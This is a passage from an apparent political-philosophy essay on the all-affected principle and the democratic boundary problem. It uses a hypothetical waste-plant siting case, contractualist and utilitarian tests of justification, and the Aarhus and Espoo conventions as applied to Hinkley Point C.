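A more serious worry is that people's stakes depend on which options are considered. Suppose the regional authority, to avoid an argument with the north, proposes two sites that are both in the south. Either would harm every southerner by 5 units. By Tännsjö's measure, the southerners have no stake, because the choice between the sites makes no difference to them. The northerners have no stake either. The authority therefore seems to owe nobody a justification, even though either site would do 400 units of harm.

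The justificatory reading gives a clear answer for every list of options, so it avoids the membership rule's problem of an equation with no solution. But it has a different problem, because the authority can choose the list that gives the answer it likes. Bauböck's version of the principle, which considers people's interests in the options on a legislature's agenda, is open to this manipulation unless the agenda itself is subject to some check.

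The natural check is to treat drawing up the list as a decision that the authority must also justify. The southerners can then ask why the north site was missing. This doesn't start a regress, in which drawing up the list of possible lists must be justified too, and so on, if we compare whatever the authority does with everything it could have done, because that includes every list it might have written.

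However, this takes us back to the reasoning that led Goodin to a global electorate. The authority could have spent the money for the plant on almost anything, including medicine for people on another continent. The membership reading would give those people votes on the plant, while the justificatory reading would give them only a claim. That claim is not always small, since someone who will die without the medicine has far more at stake than any southerner. So the justificatory reading avoids giving everyone a vote on everything, but without some limit on the options it turns every local decision into a question about the just distribution of the world's resources.

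Hultin Rosenberg proposes limiting the principle, when it is applied to the franchise, to decisions within the state's legal authority and capacity. The same limit could be used here. It would deal with the case of the authority that proposes only southern sites, because that authority plainly had the power to build in the north. It would also shorten the list of people abroad, insofar as a regional waste authority has no legal power to buy medicine for foreigners.

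But states decide what their own agencies have legal authority to do. If the regional parliament turns the north valley into a nature reserve a year before the question of the plant comes up, the authority can then truthfully say that it had no power to build there. This does not make the reasoning circular, because the southerners still have a claim to justification, which now applies to the earlier decision to create the reserve. Anyone could have foreseen that the reserve would send the next plant south, so the southerners had a stake in that decision and the parliament owed them a justification at the time. They lose the claim only if nobody could have foreseen the connection, and in that case the parliament was not rigging anything.

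The remaining disagreement is about how wide the set of options should be. This is a moral question about how far a public body's duties extend, and logic alone cannot settle it. Owen was right that any defence of the principle has to answer it.

Past political decisions also affect the figures in the comparison. Lagerspetz points out that political institutions largely create and shape people's interests, so no set of interests independent of politics is available for drawing boundaries. Perhaps the plant's burden on northerners is only 2 because an earlier government put a quarry there and the valley is already ugly. This is a bigger problem for the membership reading, whose supporters wanted a starting point that did not depend on existing states. Someone justifying a decision can start from the present situation without circularity, because today's choice cannot change the fact that the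 quarry was built. Still, a northerner could reasonably object that comparing burdens this way will send every nuisance to the place that already has the most, and a good justification would have to take that into account.

### Adjusting who is included as effects change

Fung accepts that the rule of actual effects does not identify a single group, but denies that this makes it incoherent. He distinguishes two features that Goodin treats as one. *Endogeneity* means that who is entitled to influence a choice depends on what the choice is. *Indeterminacy* means that a different set of people might have chosen differently. He argues that neither is a good reason to reject a political arrangement.

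Fung's example is a pair of neighbouring towns, A and B. Each governs itself, and for some years neither does anything that affects the other. If the border had been a few blocks over, A would have had a few more residents and made slightly different decisions, but those decisions might also have affected only people inside the new border. Both borders would then satisfy the rule that a town should include all and only the people it actually affects, so the rule would have more than one fixed point. Fung sees no harm in this, and he seems to be right, since a standard can be coherent even if more than one border meets it.

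The waste plant is a harder case because it has no fixed point, so it requires the other part of Fung's view. Fung regards the principle as regulative, meaning that it is a continuing guide to who should be included next, not a formula that fixes a demos once and for all. If A starts to build power plants whose fumes drift into B, the people of B acquire a claim to influence A's decisions, and the circle of inclusion should widen. Fung replies "Guilty as charged" to Frederick Whelan's 1983 complaint that the principle would need a different constituency for every decision.

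He avoids the endless switching between north and south by changing what people are members of. He holds that an individual should be able to influence an organization if and only if it makes decisions that "regularly or deeply" affect that individual's important interests. A regional waste authority that chooses a new site every few years will regularly affect both valleys, wherever it puts this year's plant, so both have a standing claim to influence it. This also helps with the problem of the manipulated list of options, because the claim depends on the authority's behaviour over the years, which it cannot easily hide by leaving a site off one ballot.

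The guide is useful even where nobody expects an organization to follow it perfectly. Fung reports a study by Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues, who asked the leaders of international development charities whom their organizations should answer to. The leaders named donors, board members, the people the charities were meant to help, host governments and staff. When asked whom they actually answered to, they named mostly donors and boards. The charities could begin with the groups missing from the second answer, without a complete list of everyone affected.

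Although Fung calls the resulting entitlements memberships, he defines influence so broadly that his view comes close to the justificatory reading. He counts "passive" influence, where people's interests shape a decision without their doing anything. Shareholders have it when the law requires managers to act in shareholders' interests. By that standard, southerners would have some influence over an authority that took its duty of justification seriously, even if none of them ever spoke to it. Macdonald would resist this. In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, she treats the principle as a way to distribute power inside governing institutions rather than to guide what powerful people choose to consider. Fung himself says that any institutional version of the principle must leave substantial room for active influence.

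*Voice and Vote* reaches a similar position, starting from the question of how a democracy can begin legitimately. Gillerke finds no principle that settles who should belong to the original demos, and proposes understanding legitimacy as a process in which the demos is continually reconstituted.

Continual adjustment helps more to correct errors than to prevent them, so it works best when decisions are frequent and reversible. Fung concedes that organizations will sometimes affect people who have no influence over them, and he hopes that these periods will be short. But a single decision can do most of its damage at once. If the waste authority builds a plant that will stand for forty years, the southerners gain little from joining its board after the plant is built. Fung's phrase "or deeply" gives them a claim to influence this one decision, but to honour that claim in time, the authority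 must predict whom the plant will affect, so the problem of finding people in advance remains.

### People who exist only under some options

Later correction is no help with people who would never have been born if the decision had gone the other way. Two policies that result in slightly different jobs, commutes and house moves will lead people to meet different partners and have children at different times. Tännsjö quotes Parfit's estimate that three centuries after a community chooses between two such policies, nobody alive in it would have been born if it had chosen the other one.

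Tännsjö thinks this helps the all-affected principle. Critics object that our decisions affect future people, yet we cannot give them votes. He answers that, beyond the next few generations, major political decisions do not affect future people in the ordinary sense, because those people owe their existence to the decisions and are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He argues that if we bury nuclear waste carelessly, and people in the distant future have poorer lives as a result, each of them whose life is still worth living should be glad that we did. He still believes that burying it carelessly would be wrong, but he thinks we cannot explain why by appealing to their interests.

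An example from Tännsjö is awkward for the justificatory reading. He imagines a choice between policy A, which leads to ten billion very happy people, and policy B, which leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose we appoint representatives for whichever population results. Under either policy, they would report that the people they represent are content. A government that chose B could tell each of the eleven billion that the alternative was never to have lived, and none of them could say that A would have been better for them.

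Here decision-dependence does return, and more knowledge would not remove it. The set of people to whom the government must justify itself changes with the option, and each option passes the test of justification to its own population. This resembles the case of two people and two benefits, in which either person, voting alone, confirmed that he was the right electorate. The test can still rule out a policy that would create people whose lives were not worth living, since they could ask why anyone had done this to them, and there might be no good answer. Tännsjö doubts that even these people count as affected, since the alternative would not have improved their lives, but the justificatory reading can take their protest seriously without settling that. Among policies that produce only lives worth living, however, the claims of distant future people give us no basis for choosing.

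We might try to get around this by giving a vote to everyone who might exist. With one vote each, the eleven billion possible people under B would defeat the ten billion under A, which seems a worse result than no answer. Weighting the votes by what each person stands to gain from existing would help at first. If a very happy life is worth 10 and a life barely worth living is worth 1, A wins by 100 billion to 11 billion. But if the population under B rises to 101 billion, B wins, although every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, summarizes a similar finding by Arrhenius, who imagines "guardian angels" voting on behalf of future people and shows that some versions of the all-affected principle then turn into total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring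 about the largest possible sum of well-being. Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, accepts this result, but most people would not expect a principle about having a say to commit them to total utilitarianism.

He advises that we stop trying to represent future people and have the present generation vote on what would be morally right. He relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group voting on a question with a correct answer will probably get it right if its members are, on average, better than chance. No one knows whether voters are better than chance at judging how many people there should be in the year 2400.

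A defender of the justificatory reading can reject that advice but must admit that some reasons for and against a decision are not owed to anybody in particular. Otsuka himself rejects the view that justifiability to each individual is all that matters. How much this concession weakens the justificatory reading depends on the decision. Many of the people who will live near a waste plant built to last forty years are already alive, and the authority can justify itself to them in the usual way. But when nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, nearly everyone it could harm will owe their existence to what we do in the meantime.

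## What makes a decision justifiable to the people it affects

In the waste-plant example, adding up the losses and comparing the largest individual losses both favoured the north site, but that agreement depended on the numbers. Suppose the south valley has 30 residents instead of 80. With the plant in the north, 100 people would still lose 2 units each, or 200 in total, while with the plant in the south, 30 people would now lose 5 units each, or 150 in total. The south site now has the smaller total loss, but comparing the largest individual losses still favours the north, because each southerner would lose more than any northerner would. A minister's promise to choose a site she can justify to everyone affected therefore doesn't settle where the plant will go.

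To test whether her decision is justifiable to the people it affects, she could add up everyone's interests, or she could ask, as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes, whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule she is following. She can apply either test once she knows what each person stands to lose. Jürgen Habermas and his former student Rainer Forst would ask more of her, because they think people have to work out a justification together by giving one another reasons.

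### Adding up losses and comparing them one by one

Adding up starts from a list of what each affected person would gain or lose under each option, measured on a common scale. A loss of 5 counts as 5 whoever bears it, and the right option is the one with the best total. Utilitarians give equal consideration to everyone's interests in this way, which here means putting the plant in the south. But equal consideration, a phrase Peter Singer made familiar, does not strictly require addition. A minister who looked only at the largest individual loss would also count a loss of 5 the same in either valley.

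John Rawls's standard complaint against adding up people's losses is that it ignores the separateness of persons. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, contrasts this separateness with the unity of a single life. A patient can sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid years of discomfort, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. The southerners each lose 5 units and get nothing in return. Each northerner avoids a loss of only 2, so nobody in the north avoids a loss of 200.

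Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of "principles for the general regulation of behaviour" that nobody could "reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement." Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on the reasons individuals have, each on their own behalf, for objecting to it or to the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, we compare these objections one by one, so several weak ones cannot combine to defeat a strong one.

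Suppose a rule says that a plant should go where the worst-hit resident loses least. A northerner objects that she would lose 2 if it were built in the north. But someone would lose 5 under a rule that put it in the south, so if she is reasonable she withdraws her objection. Nobody may object on behalf of a group, so her 99 neighbours, who have the same objection, must also withdraw it, and the plant goes north.

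People can object to a decision on grounds other than well-being. If the authority picked a valley because of its residents' race, they could object to the use of race as a reason, even though the plant would do them no more physical harm than if the authority had drawn lots. Someone who adds up interests has to count the insult as a further harm, which may be too small to change the total.

Critics reply that this flexibility makes Scanlon's test redundant. If people can reject a principle because it is unfair, we must already know what is unfair, and we learn nothing from the test. Scanlon's defenders answer that "it is wrong" and "it is unfair" are not admissible objections, because we reach those verdicts by comparing objections. The admissible objection is about how the principle treats a particular person, for example by counting her race against her. This avoids the circle, but the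 judgement that race is a bad reason for choosing a site is itself a moral one, so the test organizes such judgements without replacing them.

### Whether numbers should count

Refusing to combine objections protects the southerners, but it is harder to accept in other cases. In an example from John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have the same objection to being left, so the only principle that nobody could reject seems to be tossing a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. But most people think the lifeguard should go to the five.

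Some contractualists, as followers of Scanlon are called, reply that a coin toss would be right if there were one swimmer on each rock. One of the five swimmers can therefore complain that a lifeguard who tosses a coin is acting exactly as if that swimmer weren't there. The claim of another swimmer on her rock cancels the lone swimmer's claim, and hers is left over to break the tie. Otsuka objects that this swimmer's claim, taken alone, is no stronger than the lone swimmer's, and that it breaks the tie only in combination with someone else's.

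Tie-breaking does not help when the claims are unequal, and Derek Parfit devised cases of this kind in which ignoring how many people would benefit looks terrible. Suppose everyone will die at 30 unless we act. We can give one person, Blue, 40 more years, or give 5 more years each to Blue and a million others. Blue's claim to 40 years is the strongest, so comparing claims one by one favours giving them to her, a conclusion Parfit calls clearly false.

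The relevance view is a compromise that lets claims add up only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest opposing claim. Alex Voorhoeve defended a version of it in 2014. On this view, a million mild headaches could never outweigh a death, but many lost limbs might. Where the waste plant goes depends on the threshold. If a claim must be at least half as strong as its rival, the northerners' claims of 2 do not count against a claim of 5, and the plant goes north. If two-fifths is enough, they do count, and the plant goes south by 150 to 200.

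van Gils (2019) objects that every version of the relevance view works only when there are no more than two groups of competing claimants. Adding a third valley shows how it can go wrong.

| Site | Residents | Loss to each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| South | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| West | 300 | 1 | 300 |

With the threshold at two-fifths, whichever site the minister picks, another is better. The south site is better than the north site, as before. The west site is better than the south site, because a loss of 1 is too small to count against a loss of 5. The north site is better than the west site, because a loss of 1 does count against a loss of 2, and the total loss is lower at the north site.

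She could avoid the circle by measuring every claim against the strongest one in the whole case. The westerners' claims then no longer count, and the plant goes west. But if she removes the south site, the strongest remaining claim is a 2, the westerners' claims count again, and the plant goes north. An authority could therefore steer the plant west by listing a southern site it never meant to use. Van Gils urges contractualists to accept a method that can handle any number of groups, even if it sometimes lets many small claims defeat a large one.

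Parfit responded differently, by reconsidering what makes a claim strong. He suspected that people who side with the strongest claim are often moved by how badly off someone is. If Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each, most of us would spare Blue rather than the others. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of them or spare everybody 10. Blue still stands to gain the most, but helping only her seems wrong. Parfit concluded that claims should add up, and that the claims of worse-off people should have more weight.

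Lange compares two theories that build this extra weight into each person's claim while still requiring a justification to each person separately. On both, the strength of a claim depends partly on how much the person stands to gain. On *restricted prioritarianism*, which Andrew Williams proposed, it also depends on how badly off the person is in absolute terms. On the *competing claims view* of Marc Fleurbaey, Otsuka and Voorhoeve, it also depends on how badly off the person is compared with those whose interests conflict with theirs. In the case of the valley that already has a quarry, if the quarry has made the northerners' lives worse than the southerners', the figure of 2 understates each northerner's claim on both theories.

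The two theories can still disagree. In one of Lange's cases, a parent must decide where to live before learning which of two pairs of twins will be born. One move would help Anne, whose sister would be far worse off than she is. The other would help Chloe by the same amount, but Chloe's sister would be in full health. Restricted prioritarianism is indifferent between the moves because Anne and Chloe would be equally badly off in absolute terms. Lange thinks the parent should favour Chloe because she would be worse off than her sister, and modifies the competing claims view to give this result. This intuition is open to doubt, since neither move would make any difference to Chloe's sister.

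### Testing a rule by discussion

Habermas distrusted tests that one person can carry out alone. He thought Kant assumed too readily that each of us can imagine ourselves in everyone else's situation, when this works only among people who already share much of their outlook. His alternative is the discourse principle. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) writes that a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse".

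Since this does not tell people how to argue about a norm, he adds a second principle. A norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects that its general observance would have "for the interests and value-orientations of each individual". People describe their own interests and values, but they must be willing to revise those descriptions as they listen to others.

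Habermas requires an agreement based on reasons that convince everybody. If the southerners accept the plant because the minister offers them a new road and they expect no better deal, they have struck a bargain, which does not meet this requirement. If people in both valleys came to think that a plant with a road was a fair arrangement, the same offer would be part of a justification.

It is hard to say what the two valleys would agree on. Habermas's test applies to general norms, so they would have to discuss a rule for siting plants, such as "minimize the total loss" or "minimize the largest loss". Someone who expects to live near a typical share of future projects might accept the rule about totals, because it keeps burdens low on average. Someone in a small valley that larger ones will always outnumber might reject it. Unanimity may be impossible. Thomas Nagel raised a similar worry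 about Scanlon's test, that any principle of aid might seem too demanding to the rich or too meager to the destitute.

Habermas concedes that the discourse principle does not by itself show that people can justify norms without some shared background. He also thinks that outcomes deserve a presumption in their favour when people have reached them by hearing every relevant contribution and letting only the better argument decide. It is reasonable for philosophers to describe the procedure and leave the outcome to citizens, but a minister who must choose a site by Friday then has a procedure for discussion and no guidance on which site to choose.

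Forst shares Habermas's emphasis on discussion but starts from power. In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (2014), he argues that the first question of justice is who decides what people get, and only then what they get. Each person in a "context of justice", meaning people connected by rule, cooperation or domination, has a right to justification. Anyone who claims goods, rights or liberties must defend the claim "in a reciprocal and general manner". Reciprocity means that people may not claim what they would refuse to others in the same position, or assume that others share their reasons. Generality means that the reasons must hold for everyone concerned, so nobody may leave out an inconvenient person's objections.

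Forst's test therefore applies to claims together with the reasons people give for them, and a claim fails if the people who benefit from it cannot defend it to those who lose by it. If the northerners say that the plant should go south because the important families live in the northern valley, they fail the test, since they would not accept that argument from the southerners. They also fail if they rely on a religious belief that the southerners have no reason to share.

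"Minimize the total loss" and "minimize the largest loss" both seem reciprocal and general, so these two criteria don't seem to settle which principle to choose. Andrea Sangiovanni, one of the critics in Forst's volume, sees this as a difficulty for any theory that derives principles from a procedure. Such a theory has to tell us which power is illegitimate, not just that we should eliminate it. He sets the problem aside without pressing it against Forst.

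Forst's answer is to divide justice into two stages. *Fundamental justice* requires institutions in which everyone has real power to demand and challenge justifications. *Full justice* is whatever people then decide through fair democratic procedures, and philosophers should not try to calculate it beforehand. Forst also adapts from Rawls the idea that those who do worst have a kind of veto, so that people who gain more must justify this to those who gain least. That would strengthen the southerners' position without dictating the result.

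This means that Forst's view only partly supports the justificatory reading. As Owen explains in a foreword to the book, Forst thinks every human being has a moral right to justification, but only people subject to the same relations of rule have political claims. A woman in Copenhagen clearly has the moral right against the Swedish parliament. To make a political claim about Barsebäck, she would have to show that Sweden exercises power over her, and being at risk from its reactor may or may not be enough to show that.

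### Actual and hypothetical justification

Seyla Benhabib remarks that the discourse principle is about justification rather than membership, and Lagerspetz's reading fits this. He takes the principle to be a hypothetical condition, on which a norm is valid if everyone affected could accept it in rational discourse, whether or not anyone has asked them. The principle gives them no right to assent or dissent, so unlike the membership reading, it can cover people who are unable to take part.

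Habermas's word "could" supports this interpretation, but much of his argument counts against it. He wants each person's own yes or no, and says that nobody else's can substitute for it. This demand is perhaps compatible with the interpretation if a norm's validity depends on what people could accept, and actual discussion is our best evidence of what that is. Forst leaves less room for compromise, since he says that a just order needs people's assent and "not just their counterfactual assent", and that this assent must come through institutions.

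Scanlon's test is hypothetical, since it depends on what people could reasonably reject and not on what they do reject. This is an advantage when people are ill-informed or afraid. Torture is wrong even if the victim never objects. The southerners assented to the plant after the company persuaded them it was harmless, but nobody could have used the facts to justify the decision to them.

A minister can imagine the southerners agreeing to anything. Scanlon's test can partly remedy this danger if we also apply it to her procedure. A southerner could reasonably reject a principle that lets officials choose a site without asking the people nearby, because officials make mistakes about other people's lives and can hold a hearing with little effort. A hypothetical test can therefore require actual hearings. But it requires them for what they achieve, so if an official somehow knew everything a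 hearing would reveal, much of the case for holding one would disappear. Forst would still object. He imagines a great Leviathan that hands everyone what they need, and says that this might be good but would have little to do with justice.

Hypothetical tests also have to specify what the imagined people know. Suppose the only harm from a plant in the south is that one of the 30 residents will get a lung disease and lose 50 units, and nobody can predict which one. If we imagine justifying the choice *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will get sick, each southerner faces an expected loss of about 1.7, which is less than the 2 that each northerner would lose for certain, so the plant goes in the south. If we imagine justifying it *ex post*, to the resident who has the disease, her loss of 50 is much larger than 2, so the plant goes in the north.

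Scanlon favoured ex post justification in 1998, but he and most other contractualists have since moved to ex ante views or to mixtures of the two. Traffic in a large city illustrates the reason. Even careful drivers will certainly kill somebody, and ex post that person's objection is stronger than anyone else's interest in driving, so driving would be wrong. Ex ante, the same person might accept a tiny risk in return for a lifetime of benefits. But ex ante views have their own problem. If everyone faces the same odds, the policy with the lowest total loss also gives each person the lowest expected loss, so Scanlon's test gives the same result as adding up losses across people, the method it was supposed to replace.

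### Interests and will

Suppose the 30 southerners learn all the facts and volunteer to have the plant, because they don't want a hundred other people to suffer on their account. A minister who only compares losses will still send the plant north, because 5 is more than 2. That seems officious, since the claims belong to the southerners, and competent adults can usually give up a claim that exists for their own benefit. Habermas and Forst can explain this easily, since both care about what people are prepared to accept.

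If we add up interests, the plant also goes in the south, but for a different reason, and it would go there even if the southerners refused. What they want counts only to the extent that getting it is in their interests. On many accounts, getting what one wants is in one's interests to a considerable extent. Lange, for example, measures well-being by the self-interested preferences a person would have after ideal deliberation with full information. But the southerners' offer is not self-interested, so this measure leaves it out.

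Scanlon's position is subtler. In one of his examples, city officials have to move hazardous waste, which will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of anyone close by. They put up barriers and warn everybody to stay indoors. A woman whom later writers call Curious would have taken no interest in the waste, but the warnings intrigue her, so she climbs a barrier and falls ill. Critics suppose that moving the waste in secret would injure fewer people, though those injured would have had no chance to protect themselves. Secrecy would also have been better for Curious, so she seems able to reject the policy of issuing warnings.

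Most contractualists want to say that the officials must issue the warnings. They argue that Scanlon's test relies on *generic reasons*, meaning what people in a given position generally have reason to want. People generally have reason to want their safety to depend on their own informed choices, and to object to officials who hide things because they think the public too foolish to know. The test therefore depends on the value of choice to someone in Curious's position, not on her own welfare or wishes.

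Officials can apply a standard like this without knowing every citizen personally. It also explains why the minister may accept the southerners' offer, since people have reason to want the power to give up their own claims. However, it can give people with unusual values a justification that they do not recognize. In an example adapted from the work of Rahul Kumar and Elizabeth Ashford, an Amish farmer named Jeb lives under a flight path and wants nothing that air travel provides. A contractualist can tell him that he benefits from a society where everyone may pursue their own way of life, even if some ways of life expose others to a small risk. Jeb may think this benefit is too small to justify the risk of falling debris.

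### Infants, animals and people not yet born

A baby in the south valley has interests, so a test that adds up interests includes her. She cannot offer or assess reasons, but the plant will stand for forty years, and for most of that time she will be able to ask why it is there. Scanlon's test and a hypothetical version of Habermas's can therefore treat her much like an adult who is away. Forst says the right to justification does not depend on a person's capacity to exercise it, which suggests it would also protect a child who will never be able to ask.

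Justifying a decision to animals is harder. A utilitarian counts a fox's suffering directly, but Forst's right to justification belongs to persons, and Habermas describes the community of discourse as open to any subject "capable of speech and action". Lagerspetz says that the discourse principle does not presuppose agency, so one might ask what the fox would accept if it could join the discussion. But a fox that could follow an argument about siting policy would be so different from a real fox that its answer would be of little use. We can only ask what is good for the fox, and for that we need just a comparison of interests.

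Scanlon suggests two ways of dealing with animals. One is to say that his theory covers only what people owe to one another, and that cruelty to animals is wrong for other reasons. The other is to appoint trustees for the animals, to whom we would have to justify our principles. Utilitarians object to the second that hurting an animal is wrong because of its pain, not because a trustee could complain. They are surely right about animals. A contractualist can accept this and still maintain that wronging a person also involves failing to treat them as someone to whom one is answerable.

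Trustees may still be useful in practice. They can find out what the fox or the baby needs, notice an effect that the minister has overlooked, and insist that she compare the loss fairly with everyone else's. Whether she adds up the losses or compares them one by one, she needs little more than this, since both methods are based on a description of what each party stands to lose.

Trustees are not authorized by the being they speak for. Lagerspetz argues that representation is participation only when the people represented can authorize their representatives. Otherwise it is just an arrangement that might improve the decision. The baby did not choose her trustee and cannot dismiss him. He could not volunteer her for the plant, as the adult southerners volunteered themselves, because she has formed no wish to be generous. He cannot supply the personal yes or no that Habermas asks for, or revise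 her values in light of the discussion, since she has none yet. This gives a trustee a reason to be more stubborn than an adult might be on her own behalf.

Future people resemble the baby if they will exist whatever we decide. Lange argues that merely possible people have claims when the chance of their existing does not depend on our choice. If a power plant will leak radiation in a century, we can ask whether the people living nearby then could reasonably reject the principle that allowed us to build it, and a trustee can ask this on their behalf. Theories that treat morality as a bargain for mutual advantage have trouble with this case, because people a century from now can do nothing for us in return. People who do not exist yet also cannot assent through institutions, as Forst requires, so he would have to settle for hypothetical assent in their case.

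People who owe their existence to our choice are again the hard case. In an example from Parfit, Mary can have a child in summer or, slightly more conveniently, in winter. A child born in winter would have serious ailments but a life worth living, while a child born in summer would be a different, healthier person. If we judge by total well-being, Mary is wrong to choose winter because it produces less, but under Scanlon's test neither child seems able to object.

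Kumar responds that Mary shows too little respect for her future child, whoever that turns out to be, and that the winter child can complain of this even though he is no worse off. A trustee appointed before conception could make that complaint on behalf of "Mary's child" without knowing which child it will be. But the complaint is an odd one for the child himself to endorse, because he would not exist if Mary had shown that respect. Parfit proposed instead that the people who do exist should be able to object on the impartial ground that one outcome contains better lives than another. This gives the right answer about Mary, but it admits reasons that are not any particular person's complaint, and a contractualist who accepts them has moved much closer to utilitarianism.

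## Whether hearings and reasons are enough without a vote

European law already contains something like the duty of justification, at least for power stations, refineries and other large projects. Two treaties of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) entitle people to learn about such a project, comment on it and read the reasons for the decision. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 covers the public's rights in environmental decisions generally, and the Espoo Convention of 1991 covers projects that may do harm across a border. Neither gives the people it protects a vote, so we can look at how they have fared and ask whether a vote would have served them better.

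### What the Aarhus and Espoo conventions require

Most of the Aarhus rights to take part in decisions belong to "the public concerned". The *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2005) defines this as the public "affected or likely to be affected by, or having an interest in" an environmental decision. Officials can apply this definition to a proposal before anyone has decided on it. Environmental organizations that meet national requirements qualify automatically.

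When a company applies to build a nuclear power station, the authority that decides on the permit has to:

1. tell the public concerned, early on, what the company proposes, who will decide and how to comment;
2. let people take part while "all options are open";
3. show them, free of charge, the information relevant to the decision, including the expected emissions and the main alternatives the company studied;
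4. accept any comments they think relevant, in writing or at a hearing;
5. take "due account" of the outcome when it decides; and
6. publish the decision together with the reasons for it.

Members of the public concerned who have a sufficient interest, or who claim that the decision impairs their rights, can then ask a court or another independent body to review it. They can challenge its substance as well as the procedure, which is more than Owen proposed for outsiders, but the court considers only whether the decision was lawful. These rights do not depend on citizenship or residence, so a woman in Copenhagen can use them against a Swedish authority on the same terms as a Swede.

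"Due account" is a vague standard. An official who reads every objection, rejects them all and explains why seems to have met it. The convention also exempts bodies acting in a legislative capacity, so a parliament that chose the site of a power station by passing a law might owe the public nothing under these rules.

The Espoo Convention binds states towards one another. Under the version in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), before a state authorizes certain kinds of project that are likely to cause significant harm across a border, it must assess their environmental impact. It must notify any country it thinks may be affected, no later than it tells its own public. People in the affected areas abroad must get an opportunity to take part equivalent to the one people get at home. The two governments then consult. The state with the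 project must take due account of the comments and the consultation in its final decision and send the other country its reasons. If important new information turns up before work begins, either country can ask for talks about whether to revise the decision.

The consultations may cover alternatives to the project, including not building anything. This gives outsiders some protection if an authority leaves an awkward site off its list, because they can ask why. But the convention does not cover exclusively global effects. Even if Tuvalu joined, its people could probably not use the convention to demand a hearing over another country's coal plants, because sea-level rise is a global effect of everyone's emissions.

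Each convention has an article called "Right to Vote". It gives every member state one vote at the states' meetings, where they decide what to do about a member that has broken the rules.

### Hinkley Point C

The French company EDF is building Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station, on the Somerset coast in the west of England. The British government gave it planning permission in 2013 without formally notifying other countries under the Espoo Convention, because it considered significant harm abroad unlikely. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged this in the English courts. The government replied that it had taken all the necessary precautions, so there was no such risk. According to The Consultation Institute, the courts agreed with the government, and the challenge ended in failure at the Supreme Court.

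Other governments were less confident. Norway, Iceland, the Netherlands and Austria were among those who argued that the wind could carry radioactive material across Europe after an accident, according to the energy-comparison website SimplySwitch. In 2016 the Espoo Convention's compliance committee found that Britain had failed in its duties towards its neighbours. An Phoblacht (2016), an Irish republican newspaper, quoted the committee's recommendation that Britain talk to the countries that might be affected, including any that could not rule out serious harm, and agree with them "whether notification is useful at the current stage", which was a reasonable question three years after the planning decision.

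The Espoo Convention reaches people largely through their governments, which may not speak up for them. According to An Phoblacht, the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment complained in 2013 that the Irish government's reply to the committee referred to a study by Ireland's radiation experts but did not mention the effects the study predicted for Ireland after a major release.

In 2017 UNECE went further and said Britain should consider stopping work at the site, according to The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*. But when the member states met in Minsk that June, they failed to endorse any decision, which EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) called unprecedented. The UK government (2017) then wrote to Germany, offering it a chance to comment on the current environmental information. In the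 letter, the government maintained that Britain had not broken the convention and pointed out that the meeting had not endorsed the committee's recommendations.

A separate committee found that Britain had also failed to comply with the Aarhus Convention, because it had not informed the German public. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* reports the government's reply that it had consulted the public extensively before granting consent and that the plant would have no significant effect on any other country. In 2019 the Espoo states finally adopted a decision on Britain's compliance, but EDF went on building the plant. The Council of the European Union (2019) recorded that the decision passed by a three-quarters vote, although the states settled most other matters at the meeting by consensus.

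Much of the dispute was about the word "likely". A serious accident at a modern reactor is very unlikely but would be very bad. An official who asks only whether harm is likely will answer no for every well-built reactor, so no foreigner would ever be entitled to hear about one. The Aarhus committee held that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be even if the risk is very small. That is the better reading if the purpose is to consult people with a lot at stake. But the government applying the word wanted the plant, so it had an interest in the narrower reading.

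Tricastin-1 in France is a similar case to Hinkley. In 2023 the French nuclear regulator extended the reactor's life without a cross-border assessment. Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) reports that the Espoo committee found France in breach in November 2025, and that the member states have to confirm the finding at a meeting planned for December 2026. The states also have some control over which findings they confirm. A paper from the Council of the European Union sets out a 2025 proposal by the EU and its members to remove recent findings from the draft Aarhus decisions on several countries, including Britain, Spain and the Netherlands. Spain and the Netherlands were themselves among the states making the proposal, though perhaps the states only wanted more time to study the findings.

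The Hinkley case does not settle whether hearings are enough without a vote. The Germans had no hearing before the planning decision, so the case cannot show whether one would have been enough. Britons did not vote on Hinkley either. A voter in Somerset had one vote among tens of millions, in general elections that were mostly about other things. Still, the government consulted its own voters at length and overlooked people who had no votes, and supporters of the membership reading will doubt that this was a coincidence.

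### Giving outsiders some power over the result

Bauböck discusses two arrangements that go beyond a hearing, one of which is for both countries concerned to hold a referendum and adopt the proposal only if it wins a majority in each. The two Irish referendums on the Good Friday Agreement worked similarly.

Requiring separate majorities protects a small population from being outvoted by a large one. In Arrhenius's nuclear test case, the Mexicans would lose a joint referendum but could block the site that harms them in a referendum of their own. The arrangement suits a bridge or a tunnel, because neither side can build it alone and both can do without it. It works badly when a facility has to be built somewhere. In the original version of the waste-plant example, the northerners would vote down the north site and the southerners the south site, so the region would build nothing and the waste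 would stay where it is now, near people who had no veto.

Somebody must also decide who gets a vote across the border. If all Danes had voted on Barsebäck, people in northern Jutland, a long way from the reactors, would have had as much power over the result as people in Copenhagen. If only those within 40 kilometres had voted, the choice of radius might have decided the result.

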